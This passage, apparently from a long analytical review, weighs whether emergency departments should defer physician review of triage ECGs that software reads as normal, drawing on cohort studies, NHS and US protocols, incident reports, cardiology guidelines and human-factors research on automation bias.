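In the reported NPV of 94.1%, a computer reading counts as correct if at least one cardiologist agreed with it. Stanley and colleagues defend this by saying that the tracings on which the cardiologists disagreed would not have needed immediate review or changed the patient's management. They do not say this about the nine tracings that both cardiologists called abnormal, or describe what those tracings showed.

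The same counts give a rough miss rate of 9%, as the machine called nine of the 96 tracings that both cardiologists considered abnormal normal. This rate doesn't measure missed heart attacks, because many ECG abnormalities are harmless or long-standing. The cardiologists also disagreed on 82 of the 302 tracings (27%), so a different pair might have produced quite different figures.

Under the trust's "de-prioritization protocol", clinicians no longer had to review an ECG that the machine read as normal. To see whether patients moved through the department faster, Stanley and colleagues measured the time from the ECG to arrival in the ambulatory emergency care unit, which treats people who need same-day care but not admission. The mean fell from 9.88 hours in the five days before the change to 3.42 hours in the five days after it (p < 0.0001).

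It is hard to see how the protocol could have saved six and a half hours. A physician needs seconds to screen a tracing, and the median trip to find a physician took 2.8 minutes in Massachusetts. Waiting for a reading could delay a patient by hours only if tracings sat unread that long. In that case the old system was not providing immediate review, and reading tracings sooner might have shortened the wait just as much.

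The low p-value does not resolve several problems with this comparison. The study had no comparison group, and other things could have changed between the two periods. Five days is short enough for one crowded weekend or a few absent staff to shift the average. The standard deviation after the change (4.15 hours) was larger than the mean, which suggests that most patients moved quickly and that a few with very long waits could have had a large effect. The trust had also recently introduced a new computer record system, which Stanley and colleagues acknowledge made the recorded times less reliable.

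The published comparison does not separate patients whose ECG the computer read as normal from those whose ECG it read as abnormal. The protocol changed nothing for the second group, so if their waits fell by the same amount, something other than the protocol was responsible.

Stanley and colleagues suggest that the faster transfers may reflect fewer interruptions, but they did not count interruptions, and they call for research that does. They also did not follow patients to look for missed heart attacks, though a short follow-up would probably have found none. If an occlusion is missed in one of every 1,000 computer-normal tracings, as Litell, Meyers and Smith estimated, a sample of 153 would have only about a 14% chance of including one.

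### A Scottish rule that exempts chest pain

*ECG Triage Tool* (Considine and McCrimmon, 2024), a one-page chart on an NHS Scotland website, sets out a more cautious policy. A consultant or another senior doctor must review and sign every ECG from a patient with chest pain as soon as possible. For other patients, a printout that reads "Normal Sinus Rhythm" doesn't need a signature at triage. Staff put it with the patient's card, and the clinician who assesses the patient reads it then. Any other printout needs a senior doctor's signature.

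The policy defers few ECGs, and physicians still read those later. The Massachusetts department averaged 14.6 triage ECGs a day. The software labeled 34% of them "normal," and 42% of patients had no chest pain, so the same rule would spare physicians about two immediate readings a day.

Some of the patients whose tracings can wait are not at low risk of a heart attack. The chart's reasons for an ECG in patients without chest pain include shortness of breath, collapse, upper abdominal pain and arm pain without an injury, all of which can be symptoms of a heart attack. They also include sepsis, overdose and diabetic emergencies, where the ECG may reveal a different danger, such as a high potassium level.

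The wording is also a difficulty, because "normal sinus rhythm" describes only the rhythm and does not mean that the whole tracing is normal. *Sinus Rhythms*, a page on an ECG reference site, quotes Hudson and Brady's warning that the rhythm "neither confirms nor rules out any acute process or injury". The 12SL program prints the rhythm and the overall class as separate statements, so a tracing can have "normal sinus rhythm" on one line, a possible heart attack on the next, and "abnormal ECG" below. A nurse who looked only for the phrase in the chart would file that tracing before a physician had read it.

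Considine and McCrimmon probably did not intend this, since they require a signature if the printout says "anything other than" the phrase. Under that reading, a printout of "sinus bradycardia, otherwise normal ECG" would need a signature, which makes the rule stricter than the policy that Deutsch and colleagues tested. They mention that some people call the combination of normal sinus rhythm and normal ECG "normal/normal". A rule that required both statements would leave less room for error.

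The chart does not name a health board. Its first author may be Caitriona Considine, whom the Scottish Government lists as clinical lead of the emergency department at Glasgow Royal Infirmary, part of NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. This identification is based only on a surname and an initial, and even if it is correct, the hospital may not use the chart. The chart was due for review in May 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone renewed it.

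Other Scottish guidelines still have a physician read the ECG. An NHS Lanarkshire pathway published by NHS Scotland (2024) has senior staff review the ECG within ten minutes if they suspect acute coronary syndrome. For children in Glasgow, NHS Scotland's *Glasgow Emergency Paediatric ECG Guideline (GEPEG)* has the emergency physician check the tracing against a short checklist even when the machine reports it as normal. If the checklist and the machine's report are both normal, the child needs no cardiology follow-up unless there are certain warning signs, such as fainting while swimming, which call for a discussion with a cardiologist whatever the ECG shows.

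*Harbor:EKG screening* (Chappell, 2017) describes a rule at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles that let nurse practitioners sign an ECG themselves only if it was labelled "Normal Sinus Rhythm". The Scottish chart uses the same phrase for a different purpose. All other ECGs went to an attending physician or a resident in the fourth year of training. A clinician therefore looked at every tracing straight away, but the attending physician did not have to review those most likely to be normal. Whether this is as safe as a physician's reading depends on how well the nurse practitioners recognise subtle signs, which nobody seems to have measured there.

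### What changed when physicians replaced nurses in Detroit

Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit made the opposite change in July 2006, when it began requiring an emergency physician to review the first ECG within ten minutes. The triage nurse had reviewed it before then. In *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms on ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Mawri, Michaels and colleagues (2016) compared 173 STEMI patients from September 2003 to June 2006 with 167 from July 2006 to December 2009. All 340 had emergency catheterisation and treatment to reopen the artery.

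| | Nurse review | Physician review within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to call the catheterisation team (middle half) | 19 minutes (10 to 37) | 16 minutes (8 to 29) |
| Median time from arrival to reopening the artery (middle half) | 113 minutes (86 to 143) | 85 minutes (62 to 106) |

Immediate physician review can explain only a small part of the faster treatment that Mawri and colleagues attributed to it. The median call came three minutes earlier, while the artery was open 28 minutes earlier, so most of the gain came after somebody had recognised the heart attack. The catheterisation team must have become faster for other reasons. The upper quartile of call times fell by eight minutes, so the patients whose calls came latest gained somewhat more, but this too could reflect other changes over six years.

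The computer failed to identify an acute heart attack in 102 of the 340 patients (30%). This figure overstates how many would have waited under a deferral policy, because it includes every tracing that the software called abnormal for some other reason, and a physician would still see those at once. If the software labeled 4.1% of the first ECGs normal, as in McLaren's study of catheterisation alerts at two urban academic emergency departments, about 14 of the 340 patients would have waited.

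The nurses' review also differed from deferral, because a nurse who saw something alarming could fetch a physician, whatever the computer printed. Mawri and colleagues included only patients who had emergency treatment, so anyone whose heart attack went unrecognised until later is missing from both periods.

### Incidents and near misses

*A middle-aged woman with chest pain and a “normal” ECG in triage*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a patient whose triage ECG no physician saw. She later collapsed in triage with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood. Staff resuscitated her, and she survived without brain damage. The main artery at the front of her heart was completely blocked.

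Smith does not say whether the hospital had a deferral policy or whether staff failed to show anyone the tracing. Under the Scottish rule, a senior doctor would have seen it because the patient had chest pain, but might not have acted on it. Smith's evidence that the tracing was abnormal includes a formula that combines the ST elevation in lead V3, the QT interval and the height of the R wave in V4, which a physician between two other tasks is unlikely to calculate.

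A physician may also never review a deferred ECG. *Coroner's Finding*, an online summary of a death in South Australia, lists an emergency ECG that the treating physician never reviewed as one of the causes. The patient had a blunt chest injury and went home before staff had finished the tests. The summary does not mention a computer reading. It recommends that staff show ECGs to senior emergency doctors, who must sign them. Deferral removes that signature at triage, so a department that adopts it needs another way to find the ECGs of patients who leave before a physician sees them.

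Cases in which the software flagged an abnormality and people missed the heart attack are easier to find. In *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services*, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, reviewed nine investigations by ambulance trusts into missed STEMIs. The software had printed "STEMI" on one of the ECGs and reported some other abnormality on the other eight, so it had called none of them normal. In a separate case, the machine indicated a probable heart attack in a 29-year-old woman, but two experienced crew members read the tracing as normal. She decided not to go to hospital and died the same day.

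Deferral would not have delayed a physician's review of any of these tracings. They show that people sometimes overrule a correct computer reading, but not how often a "normal" reading is wrong. HSSIB heard of, but did not count, cases in which the software read an abnormal ECG as normal.

HSSIB also found problems that could make a computer's "normal" reading less reliable than in the cohort studies. Ambulance crews did not always enter the patient's age and sex, and the software then defaulted to a man aged 45 or 50. They sometimes placed the limb electrodes on the torso, which changes the shape of the waves. One manufacturer used an algorithm about 40 years old and knew of no updates. These findings concern portable ambulance monitors, but a hospital could check its triage machines for the same problems.

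The shortage of published incidents at hospitals that defer review is weak evidence of safety. HSSIB concluded that staff probably report few problems with ECG machines unless they lead directly to harm, and manufacturers told HSSIB that they receive few investigation reports. A delayed diagnosis after a normal printout may never be recognized as an incident, because the patient eventually receives the right treatment.

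### Ways to reduce interruptions and keep prompt review

Hospitals could begin by recording fewer triage ECGs. Noll and colleagues described a "creep" towards more of them in Detroit, where many did not meet the hospital's own criteria. Recording fewer might also help sicker patients. Arlo Weltge, an emergency physician in Houston, warns in Relias Media's *ECG Overload?* that patients who go straight to a bed may wait longer for an ECG when staff are busy recording them on low-risk people at triage. But narrower criteria would miss some heart attacks that cause no chest pain, because those patients would have no ECG for a physician to review.

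Another approach is to give the task to one person. At Royal Stoke University Hospital in England, UHNM's *Chest Pain SOP Ambulance Assessment* (2022) assigns the ECGs of ambulance patients who cannot walk to a named clinician in the assessment area or a senior doctor in the resuscitation area. The patient is not moved until one of them has reviewed the ECG. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, senior residents are the first to read all emergency ECGs (Bilello, Pascheles and colleagues, *Getting to the heart of the issue*, 2020).

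Assigning one person to read the tracings spares everyone else the interruptions, but that person is still interrupted. This helps most if the reader's other work is less demanding, and a doctor responsible for the resuscitation area may have the most demanding work in the department.

Bronson Methodist Hospital in Michigan tried to make reading the ECG part of seeing the patient. According to Relias Media's *Dramatically cut delays in review of an EKG*, a technician records the ECG at triage, takes the patient to a treatment room and hands the tracing to the clinician who is about to see that patient. The clinician reads it with the patient present and doesn't have to read ECGs from other clinicians' patients between other duties. This works only when a room and a clinician are free, but deferral matters most when both are occupied.

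Remote viewing saves the technician a trip to the physician. At Harbor-UCLA, once an ECG was in the electronic record, a nurse practitioner could telephone an attending physician to screen it on a computer. The call still interrupts the physician. A silent alert would let the physician finish a task before looking, provided that someone followed up unread tracings before the ten-minute limit. *Push Notifications Reduce Emergency Department Response Times* tested alerts for ECGs sent from ambulances in a before-and-after study, but it aimed to speed up treatment, not to reduce interruptions.

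Physicians could seldom use the ten minutes to read several tracings together. Villarroel and colleagues counted 14.6 triage ECGs a day. If tracings arrived at random around the clock at that rate, the chance of another arriving within ten minutes would be about 10%, though it would be higher at busy times. The benefit of an alert would therefore come mainly from reading each tracing at a better moment.

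A second algorithm could identify ECGs that still need immediate review after the computer reads them as normal. Smith and colleagues compared a neural network from the company Cardiologs with Veritas, a conventional program, on 1,473 emergency department ECGs. Veritas classified 364 as normal, including five emergencies, while the network classified 493 as normal, including two. Using the network would have let physicians defer more readings with fewer missed emergencies, although the difference between five and two could easily be due to chance.

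The best test of a newer program, ECG Buddy, in a working emergency department comes from Busan, South Korea. For a year, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed physicians the program's output on alternate days (*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*). Physicians kept full responsibility for every decision. On days when they could not see the output, the program identified 96.7% of the STEMIs that an expert panel found on the tracings, and the physicians identified 68.3%. The program also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 75.9% compared with 84.5% for the physicians.

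On days when physicians saw the output, the mean time from arrival to reopening the artery was 40 minutes, compared with 47 on the other days. Admitted patients also went home four days sooner on average. Treating patients seven minutes sooner is unlikely to shorten their hospital stay by four days, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers did not fully adjust for. In-hospital mortality was about the same.

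Choi and colleagues did not report interruptions, but the specificity allows a rough estimate of how many such a check would cause. If it flagged 24% of the 6.6 tracings a day that deferral would cover in Massachusetts, physicians would still have to read one or two immediately, and about five could wait. The number flagged would probably be lower, because another program would already have called these tracings normal. The detection rate would probably be lower too, because the panel in Busan looked for STEMI, and the heart attacks among patients with computer-normal ECGs are mostly subtler.

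## What professional guidance says

American and European cardiology guidelines recommend that someone interpret an ECG within ten minutes if a patient might be having a heart attack. They expect a trained person to do this, though not necessarily a physician. Deferral therefore conflicts with the guidelines for patients with chest pain and for many with other symptoms.

### The ten-minute rule

Under the 2021 American guideline on chest pain, everyone with acute chest pain, in any setting, should have an ECG "acquired and reviewed for STEMI within 10 minutes of arrival" (as reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*). This is a Class 1 recommendation, the strongest grade, but it rests on limited data (evidence level C-LD).

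For patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a newer American guideline, Rao and colleagues' *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (2025), recommends "acquisition and interpretation of an ECG within 10 minutes". The recommendation is also Class 1, with a level of B-NR, meaning moderate evidence from nonrandomized studies.

Neither recommendation specifies who should read the ECG. However, Rao and colleagues describe the goal as interpretation "by a trained clinician" when explaining theirs. They also write that trained paramedics can identify STEMI on an ECG with high accuracy, so they evidently do not reserve the task for physicians.

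European guidance is more explicit about who should read the ECG. A qualified emergency medical technician or a physician should interpret it within ten minutes of first medical contact, defined as the moment when a professional who can record and interpret an ECG, including a nurse, first assesses the patient.

| Guidance | Patients | Task within ten minutes | Reader | Strength and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
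| American, 2021 | Acute chest pain | Record an ECG and review it for STEMI | Not named | Class 1, limited data |
| American, 2025 | Suspected ACS | Record and interpret an ECG | A trained clinician, according to the explanation | Class 1, moderate non-randomised evidence |
| European | Suspected ACS | Record and interpret an ECG | A qualified technician or a physician | Class I, one randomised trial or large non-randomised studies |

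### The evidence behind the rule

The rule's main purpose is to find STEMI early. Rao and colleagues want no more than 90 minutes to pass between first medical contact and the start of the procedure that reopens the artery. They cite research in which each 30 minutes of delay was associated with a 7.5% higher relative risk of death within a year. Waiting an hour for someone to read a STEMI tracing would use up two thirds of that time.

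For the recommendation on hospital care, Rao and colleagues cite two registry studies by Diercks and colleagues. The 2006 study looked at how often patients waited more than ten minutes for an ECG and what happened to them. Its 63,478 patients all had high-risk ACS without ST elevation, so they were not the patients the rule is mainly meant to find. The 2009 study examined the use of ECGs recorded before patients with STEMI reached hospital.

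Both studies examined how early staff recorded the ECG, and they support recording it promptly. They did not compare reading a computer-normal tracing immediately with reading it later, so they do not show whether an immediate reading benefits patients. Deferral departs from the guideline, but the guideline adds little evidence that deferral harms patients.

Both studies were also more than a decade old when the 2021 guideline rated the evidence as limited. The higher 2025 rating seems to come from a different judgement of old research, or from the change in the recommendation's wording.

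Hospitals have often taken longer than the ten-minute target just to record the ECG. *Door-to-ECG time in patients with chest pain presenting to the ED*, a registry study from the mid-2000s, found that only 40.9% of patients with STEMI and 34% of patients with other kinds of ACS had an ECG within ten minutes of arrival. Hospitals may well be faster now.

The American Heart Association has a quality measure called "ECG within 10 minutes of Arrival". If the measure counts only whether the ECG is recorded in that time, as its name suggests, a hospital could score perfectly even if no physician reviewed the ECGs that the computer reads as normal.

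### Repeating the ECG

The American guideline also recommends repeating the ECG when the first is not diagnostic, especially if staff strongly suspect ACS, the symptoms persist or the patient gets worse. Rao and colleagues report that 11% of patients with STEMI in one registry had a non-diagnostic first ECG, and that another ECG showed the STEMI within 90 minutes in 72.4% of them. In a study of 728 ambulance patients who had several ECGs, 8% had a non-diagnostic first ECG and then one that showed a STEMI, a median of 12 minutes later.

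These figures show how quickly a tracing can change, but they do not give the risk after a computer-normal ECG, because many non-diagnostic tracings are not normal. A department that defers physician review would need nurses to repeat the ECG when a waiting patient's pain continues or returns, and to show a physician any new tracing that the software does not read as normal. Otherwise deferral would delay both the physician's reading of the first ECG and the decision to record a second.

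### What cardiology societies say about computer readings

Guidance on computer readings is separate from the ten-minute rule. The main American statement is *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, which Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) wrote for the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society. They thought diagnostic software was improving, but that "physician overreading and confirmation of computer-based ECGs is required". One problem they describe is that different systems can measure the same reference tracings differently enough to change the diagnosis.

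This requirement calls for a physician but sets no deadline. The ten-minute rule does not require a physician. Bracey, Meyers and Smith argued in their 2022 editorial that emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG. Their advice may be good, but it goes further than either American text, and it also covers patients not suspected of having a heart attack, to whom the ten-minute rule does not apply.

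Deferral is compatible with the 2007 requirement and with GE Healthcare's instructions, which require physician review, if the treating physician later reads the tracing at the bedside. A policy under which no physician ever reads the tracing violates both.

Kligfield has also called the overread "mandatory" in a news release from NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital where he and colleagues examined 4,297 consecutive ECGs. Physicians had to revise the computer's statement about the heart's rhythm in 13.2% of them. Nearly half of the errors were in patients with pacemakers, and the revision rate without these patients was 7.8%.

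These numbers are a good reason to have a physician check computer reports in general. They are much weaker evidence against deferring review of ECGs read as normal, because they cover ECGs of all kinds, and software should seldom label a paced rhythm "normal ECG". They also include all corrections to the rhythm, urgent or not.

It is unclear how much training the 2025 guideline's "trained clinician" needs. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003) reviewed proposed standards for training and testing and found that most were based on consensus rather than on trials with patient outcomes. A hospital that wanted nurses to do the ten-minute reading could not take a proven standard from that literature, so it would have to test its own nurses, preferably on tracings that include some the software had called normal despite an occlusion.

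### Emergency medicine colleges and artificial intelligence

The American College of Emergency Physicians helped write and endorsed the 2025 guideline, so the college supports the ten-minute rule for suspected ACS. In Britain, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) lists 45 position and advisory statements on its website, but no title mentions ECGs. The closest are a 2011 joint statement on triage and a statement on artificial intelligence.

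The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Position Statement regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers machine learning and "other emerging technologies". That description fits a neural network that a hospital might use to check computer-normal tracings a second time, but it hardly fits a rule-based program such as 12SL. Most of the advice would be sensible for either kind of program.

The college wants evidence from British emergency departments and a demonstration that the program works on the hospital's own data. It also asks how the program performs at a condition's typical prevalence in those departments. This matters for deferral because the negative predictive value depends on prevalence. East Lancashire met part of this standard by testing its machines on its own tracings.

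The college expects a hospital that adopts a program to keep monitoring the results and to have a procedure for cases where the program's findings conflict with other evidence. To monitor deferral, a hospital could check whether patients whose triage ECGs the computer read as normal later had emergency catheterisation or were diagnosed with a heart attack. East Lancashire has not published this kind of follow-up.

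The college also requires that emergency clinicians be able to use their own judgement to override the program, a condition that is harder for deferral to meet. A physician cannot override the reading of a tracing they have not seen, so during the wait this safeguard depends on the triage nurse. A nurse who is worried about the patient can still fetch a physician, but one without ECG training can judge only the symptoms.

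### Whether software can satisfy the rule

A defender of deferral could argue that the software itself interprets the ECG, well within ten minutes. The 2021 recommendation does not specify who must interpret the ECG, and GE Healthcare describes the program's output as an initial interpretation. The wording of the 2025 recommendation, taken alone, would also allow this argument.

Rao and colleagues specify in their explanation that a trained clinician interprets the tracing, so a computer reading alone does not satisfy the rule. The European guidance is plainer on this point because it names a technician or a physician. A nurse or technician who only copies down the word "normal" has not interpreted the tracing either, but one who was trained to read it and did so would satisfy the rule.

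A more persuasive argument is that deferral departs from the rule's wording but serves its purpose. The American guidelines recommend an early ECG mainly to find STEMI, and Deutsch and colleagues found none among the tracings that the computer read as normal. If software can exclude STEMI almost perfectly, an immediate human reading adds little to that search.

This argument is weaker in Europe. European guidance also treats ST elevation as the main sign of a blocked artery, but it recommends immediate treatment for patients with other ECG findings that can indicate one. A program that never missed a STEMI could still miss some of these patients.

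### Chest pain and other complaints

For patients with acute chest pain, deferral breaches the 2021 guideline unless a trained person reads the tracing within ten minutes of arrival. A physician who sees the patient that quickly would satisfy the rule, but would have little need to defer the review. The policy that Deutsch and colleagues studied would include these patients. The Scottish chart largely avoids the conflict by exempting patients with chest pain, although the senior doctor's review it requires "as soon as possible" may take longer than ten minutes to happen.

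Some conflict remains even if chest pain is exempt, because the 2025 guideline and European guidance apply to suspected ACS, whatever the symptom. European guidance treats breathlessness and pain in the upper abdomen, arm, neck or jaw as equivalent to chest pain. The Scottish chart allows delayed review of a normal tracing for three of these symptoms: breathlessness, upper abdominal pain, and arm pain without an injury.

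How the guidelines apply depends largely on what counts as suspicion. A nurse who records an ECG because a patient's jaw pain might come from the heart suspects ACS in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would be odd to then treat the patient as someone in whom nobody suspects it. A hospital with a broad triage protocol, like the one in Massachusetts, could reply that the protocol is a precaution and that real suspicion begins only when a clinician has considered the patient's age, history and symptoms. The guidelines' wording leaves some room for this reply, but it is not convincing for a patient whose symptom is on the European list.

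Cardiologists' guidance on ACS clearly does not set a deadline for physician review of ECGs recorded for other reasons, such as an overdose or a suspected abnormal potassium level. A physician may still need to see these ECGs quickly, because they could show a dangerous rhythm.

A policy that stayed within the guidelines would therefore defer few readings. Exempting chest pain already reduces the estimated number of deferred readings in Massachusetts to 2.8 a day, and exempting equivalent symptoms would reduce it further.

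Guidelines are not law, and a hospital can depart from them if it has good reasons. In *Missed STEMI Time Frames Will Complicate ED Malpractice Defense*, Kendall McKenzie, who chairs the emergency medicine department at the University of Mississippi Medical Center, notes that guidelines "don't necessarily set the standard of care". But he also advises departments to record ECGs for a broad range of symptoms and to review them immediately for STEMI, so he is not recommending deferral. If a hospital deferred physician review of a chest pain patient's ECG and the computer had misread it, the hospital would have to defend both the computer's error and its own decision to depart from a Class 1 recommendation.

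Hospitals could also interrupt physicians less often without breaking the ten-minute rule. A suitably trained nurse or paramedic could promptly read each tracing that the computer labels normal, much as nurse practitioners did at Harbor-UCLA, and the treating physician could then review it at the bedside.

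## Whether the practice is sound reliance or automation bias

A department that defers physician review knows the computer is imperfect, but relying on it isn't necessarily a mistake, since departments also rely on imperfect physicians. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have tried to define when relying on a fallible machine is reasonable.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

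In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because so many of its alarms are false. Abuse occurs when designers or managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it.

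Automation bias, in which people rely on an aid despite evidence that it is wrong, is a kind of misuse. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, and failing to act because the aid gives no alert is an omission error. A physician who looks at a tracing but misses an occlusion because the printout reads "normal ECG" makes an omission error.

Complacency is a related failure, in which people check a machine less than they should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Emergency physicians usually work in these conditions.

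Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

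Deferring physician review of triage ECGs is misuse of the software if it misses too many abnormalities. Requiring immediate review could also be a mistake, in this case disuse, if interrupting a physician for every computer-normal ECG does more harm than the readings prevent.

### A clinician at the tracing and a department writing a rule

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that software diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders in 988 Swedish primary care patients and was wrong in 89. Physicians left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate anticoagulant treatment, which raises the risk of bleeding. Automation bias probably explains some of the physicians' failures to correct the software, although some physicians might have misread the rhythm even without seeing the computer's diagnosis.

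Under deferral, the department decides in advance, with access to published error rates, which tracings a physician will read later. Nobody reads a tracing and then drops their own interpretation in favor of the computer's. If a deferred tracing shows an occlusion, the result for the patient is the same as that of an omission error, but neither the nurse nor the physician has ignored contrary evidence. Whether the department made a mistake depends on what it knew about the risks and costs when it wrote the rule.

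A bad deferral policy is better described as what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation than as automation bias, because managers make the decision and other people deal with the consequences. A department could choose a program with an excellent record and still introduce it badly, for example by giving nurses no instructions for a patient whose pain gets worse.

According to a lecture on automation failure published by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. The computer's reading is only advice when a physician checks it immediately, but under deferral it determines who waits, and in the meantime no physician has seen the tracing.

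Immediate review is also open to automation bias. A physician interrupted to look at a tracing already labelled "normal ECG" is working in the conditions that produce complacency, and may give it only a cursory look. Under deferral, the treating physician reads the same label later, but with the patient present and more reason to think about the tracing.

### The case for sound reliance

The argument for deferral rests on five premises:

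- The department trusts only the "normal" reading, where the software errs least.
- Researchers have measured how often this reading is wrong.
- Checking it immediately has a cost.
- Physicians who check it also make mistakes.
- The department postpones the physician's reading but does not abolish it.

Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust in a particular function rather than the whole machine. The distinction matters for ECG software, which is often wrong overall. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* examined tracings from 526 patients and found that the software had misinterpreted about 39%. In a study by Stanley and colleagues in East Lancashire, both cardiologists rejected 12.1% of the machine's "abnormal" readings but only 5.9% of its "normal" ones. Even critics accept that "normal" is usually right. *How unreliable are computer algorithms in the Diagnosis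 of STEMI?*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, says that a reader can trust a "normal" reading "most of the time, but obviously not all the time".

However, a "normal" reading is right so often partly because few of the patients are having a heart attack. The same reading deserves less trust in a 60-year-old with crushing chest pain than in a 25-year-old who fainted in a hot room. Lee and See think trust should change with the context, and it does not under a rule that treats these two patients alike.

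Researchers have measured the error rate fairly well for STEMI with the 12SL program, but much less well for OMI or for other manufacturers' programs. In the largest cohort for STEMI with 12SL, there were no errors, which excluded a rate above 0.16%.

Automation bias may also have affected the measurements. REBEL EM notes that in the study by Hughes and colleagues, the physicians who originally interpreted the ECGs could see the computer's reading. If that reading influenced them, they would have agreed with it too often and made the software look more accurate than it was.

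Cardiologists in East Lancashire, who could not see the machine's reading, made 306 readings of the 153 machine-normal tracings and judged the tracing abnormal in 56 (18%). Cardiologists in Massachusetts, who read tracings as part of routine work and probably saw the computer's statement, disagreed with only 3.3%. Seeing the statement may explain the difference, but the machines and cardiologists were also different, and cardiologists in the study by Winters and colleagues disagreed with 18.6% of the readings. Studies that also checked patients' diagnoses are less vulnerable to any influence from the computer's statement.

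Interruptions do burden physicians, but how much is uncertain. Deferral would save physicians only a few minutes a day, and the evidence that interruptions cause errors in the interrupted task comes mainly from one small study of prescribing.

Physicians and software seem to miss many of the same ECGs, so physician review adds less protection than physicians' general accuracy would suggest. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, physicians recognised 82% of STEMIs while switching between tasks, but McLaren found that they immediately recognised only six of 16 occlusions that the software had labelled normal. Smith, Meyers and colleagues, who oppose deferral, write that most emergency clinicians "are not equipped to make an accurate diagnosis" on many of these subtle ECGs.

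Even imperfect physician review helps the patients whose occlusions it catches, and training might improve it. Ken Grauer, commenting on McLaren's cases, believes that emergency physicians can learn to recognise most subtle occlusions within seconds. If he is right, deferral loses more of the benefit of review in a department with well-trained readers.

Departments differ in whether they only postpone the reading. Deutsch and colleagues and REBEL EM describe a delay, but the East Lancashire protocol removed the need for a clinician to review these tracings, and its published description does not require a later reading. Some patients also leave before anyone assesses them. At the Massachusetts department, this would be perhaps nine or ten patients a year if it deferred 2,400 readings. Someone would have to read their tracings and telephone any patient who needed to come back.

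### The case against

Critics argue that missing a heart attack is far worse than interrupting a physician. Some of the missed occlusions are in large arteries. In Smith, Meyers and colleagues' series of 42 patients, the most common site was the main artery at the front of the heart, with 18 cases. The woman who went into cardiac arrest in triage, described on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, had a blockage in the same artery.

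This difference in severity matters, but it can't settle the question alone, because it would equally justify having two physicians read every tracing or repeating the ECG every 15 minutes for everyone in the waiting room. Departments do neither because at some point extra checks take too much care away from other patients. Critics therefore also need to show that missed cases are common enough, and that physicians would recognise enough of them, to justify immediate review.

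The length of the wait matters too. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes another case, in which a 30-year-old man came to triage with severe chest pain and the computer labelled his ECG normal. The emergency physician noticed ST elevation in the lower leads with reciprocal depression in lead aVL and ordered a second ECG. That ECG, taken 15 minutes after the first, clearly showed a STEMI. The man's circumflex artery, which supplies the side and back of the heart, was completely blocked, and he received a stent. The blog notes that he might otherwise have waited for hours.

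Deferral would have done him little harm in a department where a physician saw him within 15 minutes, or where a nurse repeated the ECG because he was still in pain. A blood test is a weaker safeguard. Smith comments in a post by McLaren that the first troponin is negative in 25% of patients even with a full-blown STEMI, because the protein takes time to reach the blood. A department with long waits would need a firm rule for repeating ECGs, but nurses have the least time to follow such a rule when waits are long.

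Critics can also argue that the word "normal" may influence the physician who eventually reads the tracing. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians changed about 30% of the computer's reports. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The low rate in the least experienced group might mean that they trust the computer too much, but the rate did not rise steadily with experience, and nobody checked which changes were correct.

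The objection that a "normal" label biases the physician's reading also applies to immediate review, because the label is on the printout whenever the physician reads it. Deferral could make the problem worse if physicians assume that a patient who was allowed to wait must have a harmless ECG. A department could reduce the label's influence by hiding it until the physician has recorded a reading.

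A more serious weakness is that departments may not know their own error rate. Physicians who look at every tracing can notice when the software starts making mistakes, but under deferral they see the computer-normal ones later and may not report an error as a failure of the policy. Published rates are not a complete substitute, because a hospital with an old version of the software may have a higher error rate than the cohort studies found. In the study of 159,630 ECGs, physicians changed the reports of older versions of 12SL more often.

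Monitoring is especially important because the case for deferral depends almost entirely on the software's past results. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine: its performance, the way it works, and whether people are using it as its designers intended. They add that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. The way 12SL works is less reassuring than its record, since its rules can count the tall T waves of an early occlusion as a sign of a harmless variant. GE Healthcare also intended a physician to review the output, so deferral is consistent with the intended use only if the later reading takes place.

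### How many readings it takes to help one patient

The number of immediate readings needed to catch one heart attack depends on how many computer-normal ECGs hide one and how many of these physicians recognise:

readings per heart attack caught = computer-normal ECGs ÷ (missed heart attacks × share recognised)

The software would miss about two STEMIs (2.05 before rounding) per 4,500 computer-normal ECGs, if it labels 4.1% of STEMIs normal as in McLaren's study. If physicians immediately recognise about a third of them, as they did there, the calculation is:

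4,500 ÷ (2.05 × ⅓) ≈ 6,600

At 30 seconds each, 6,600 readings take 55 hours. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues recorded three changes in management near Montreal, a rate of one per 350 readings, or about three hours of reading. That rate is much more favourable to immediate review.

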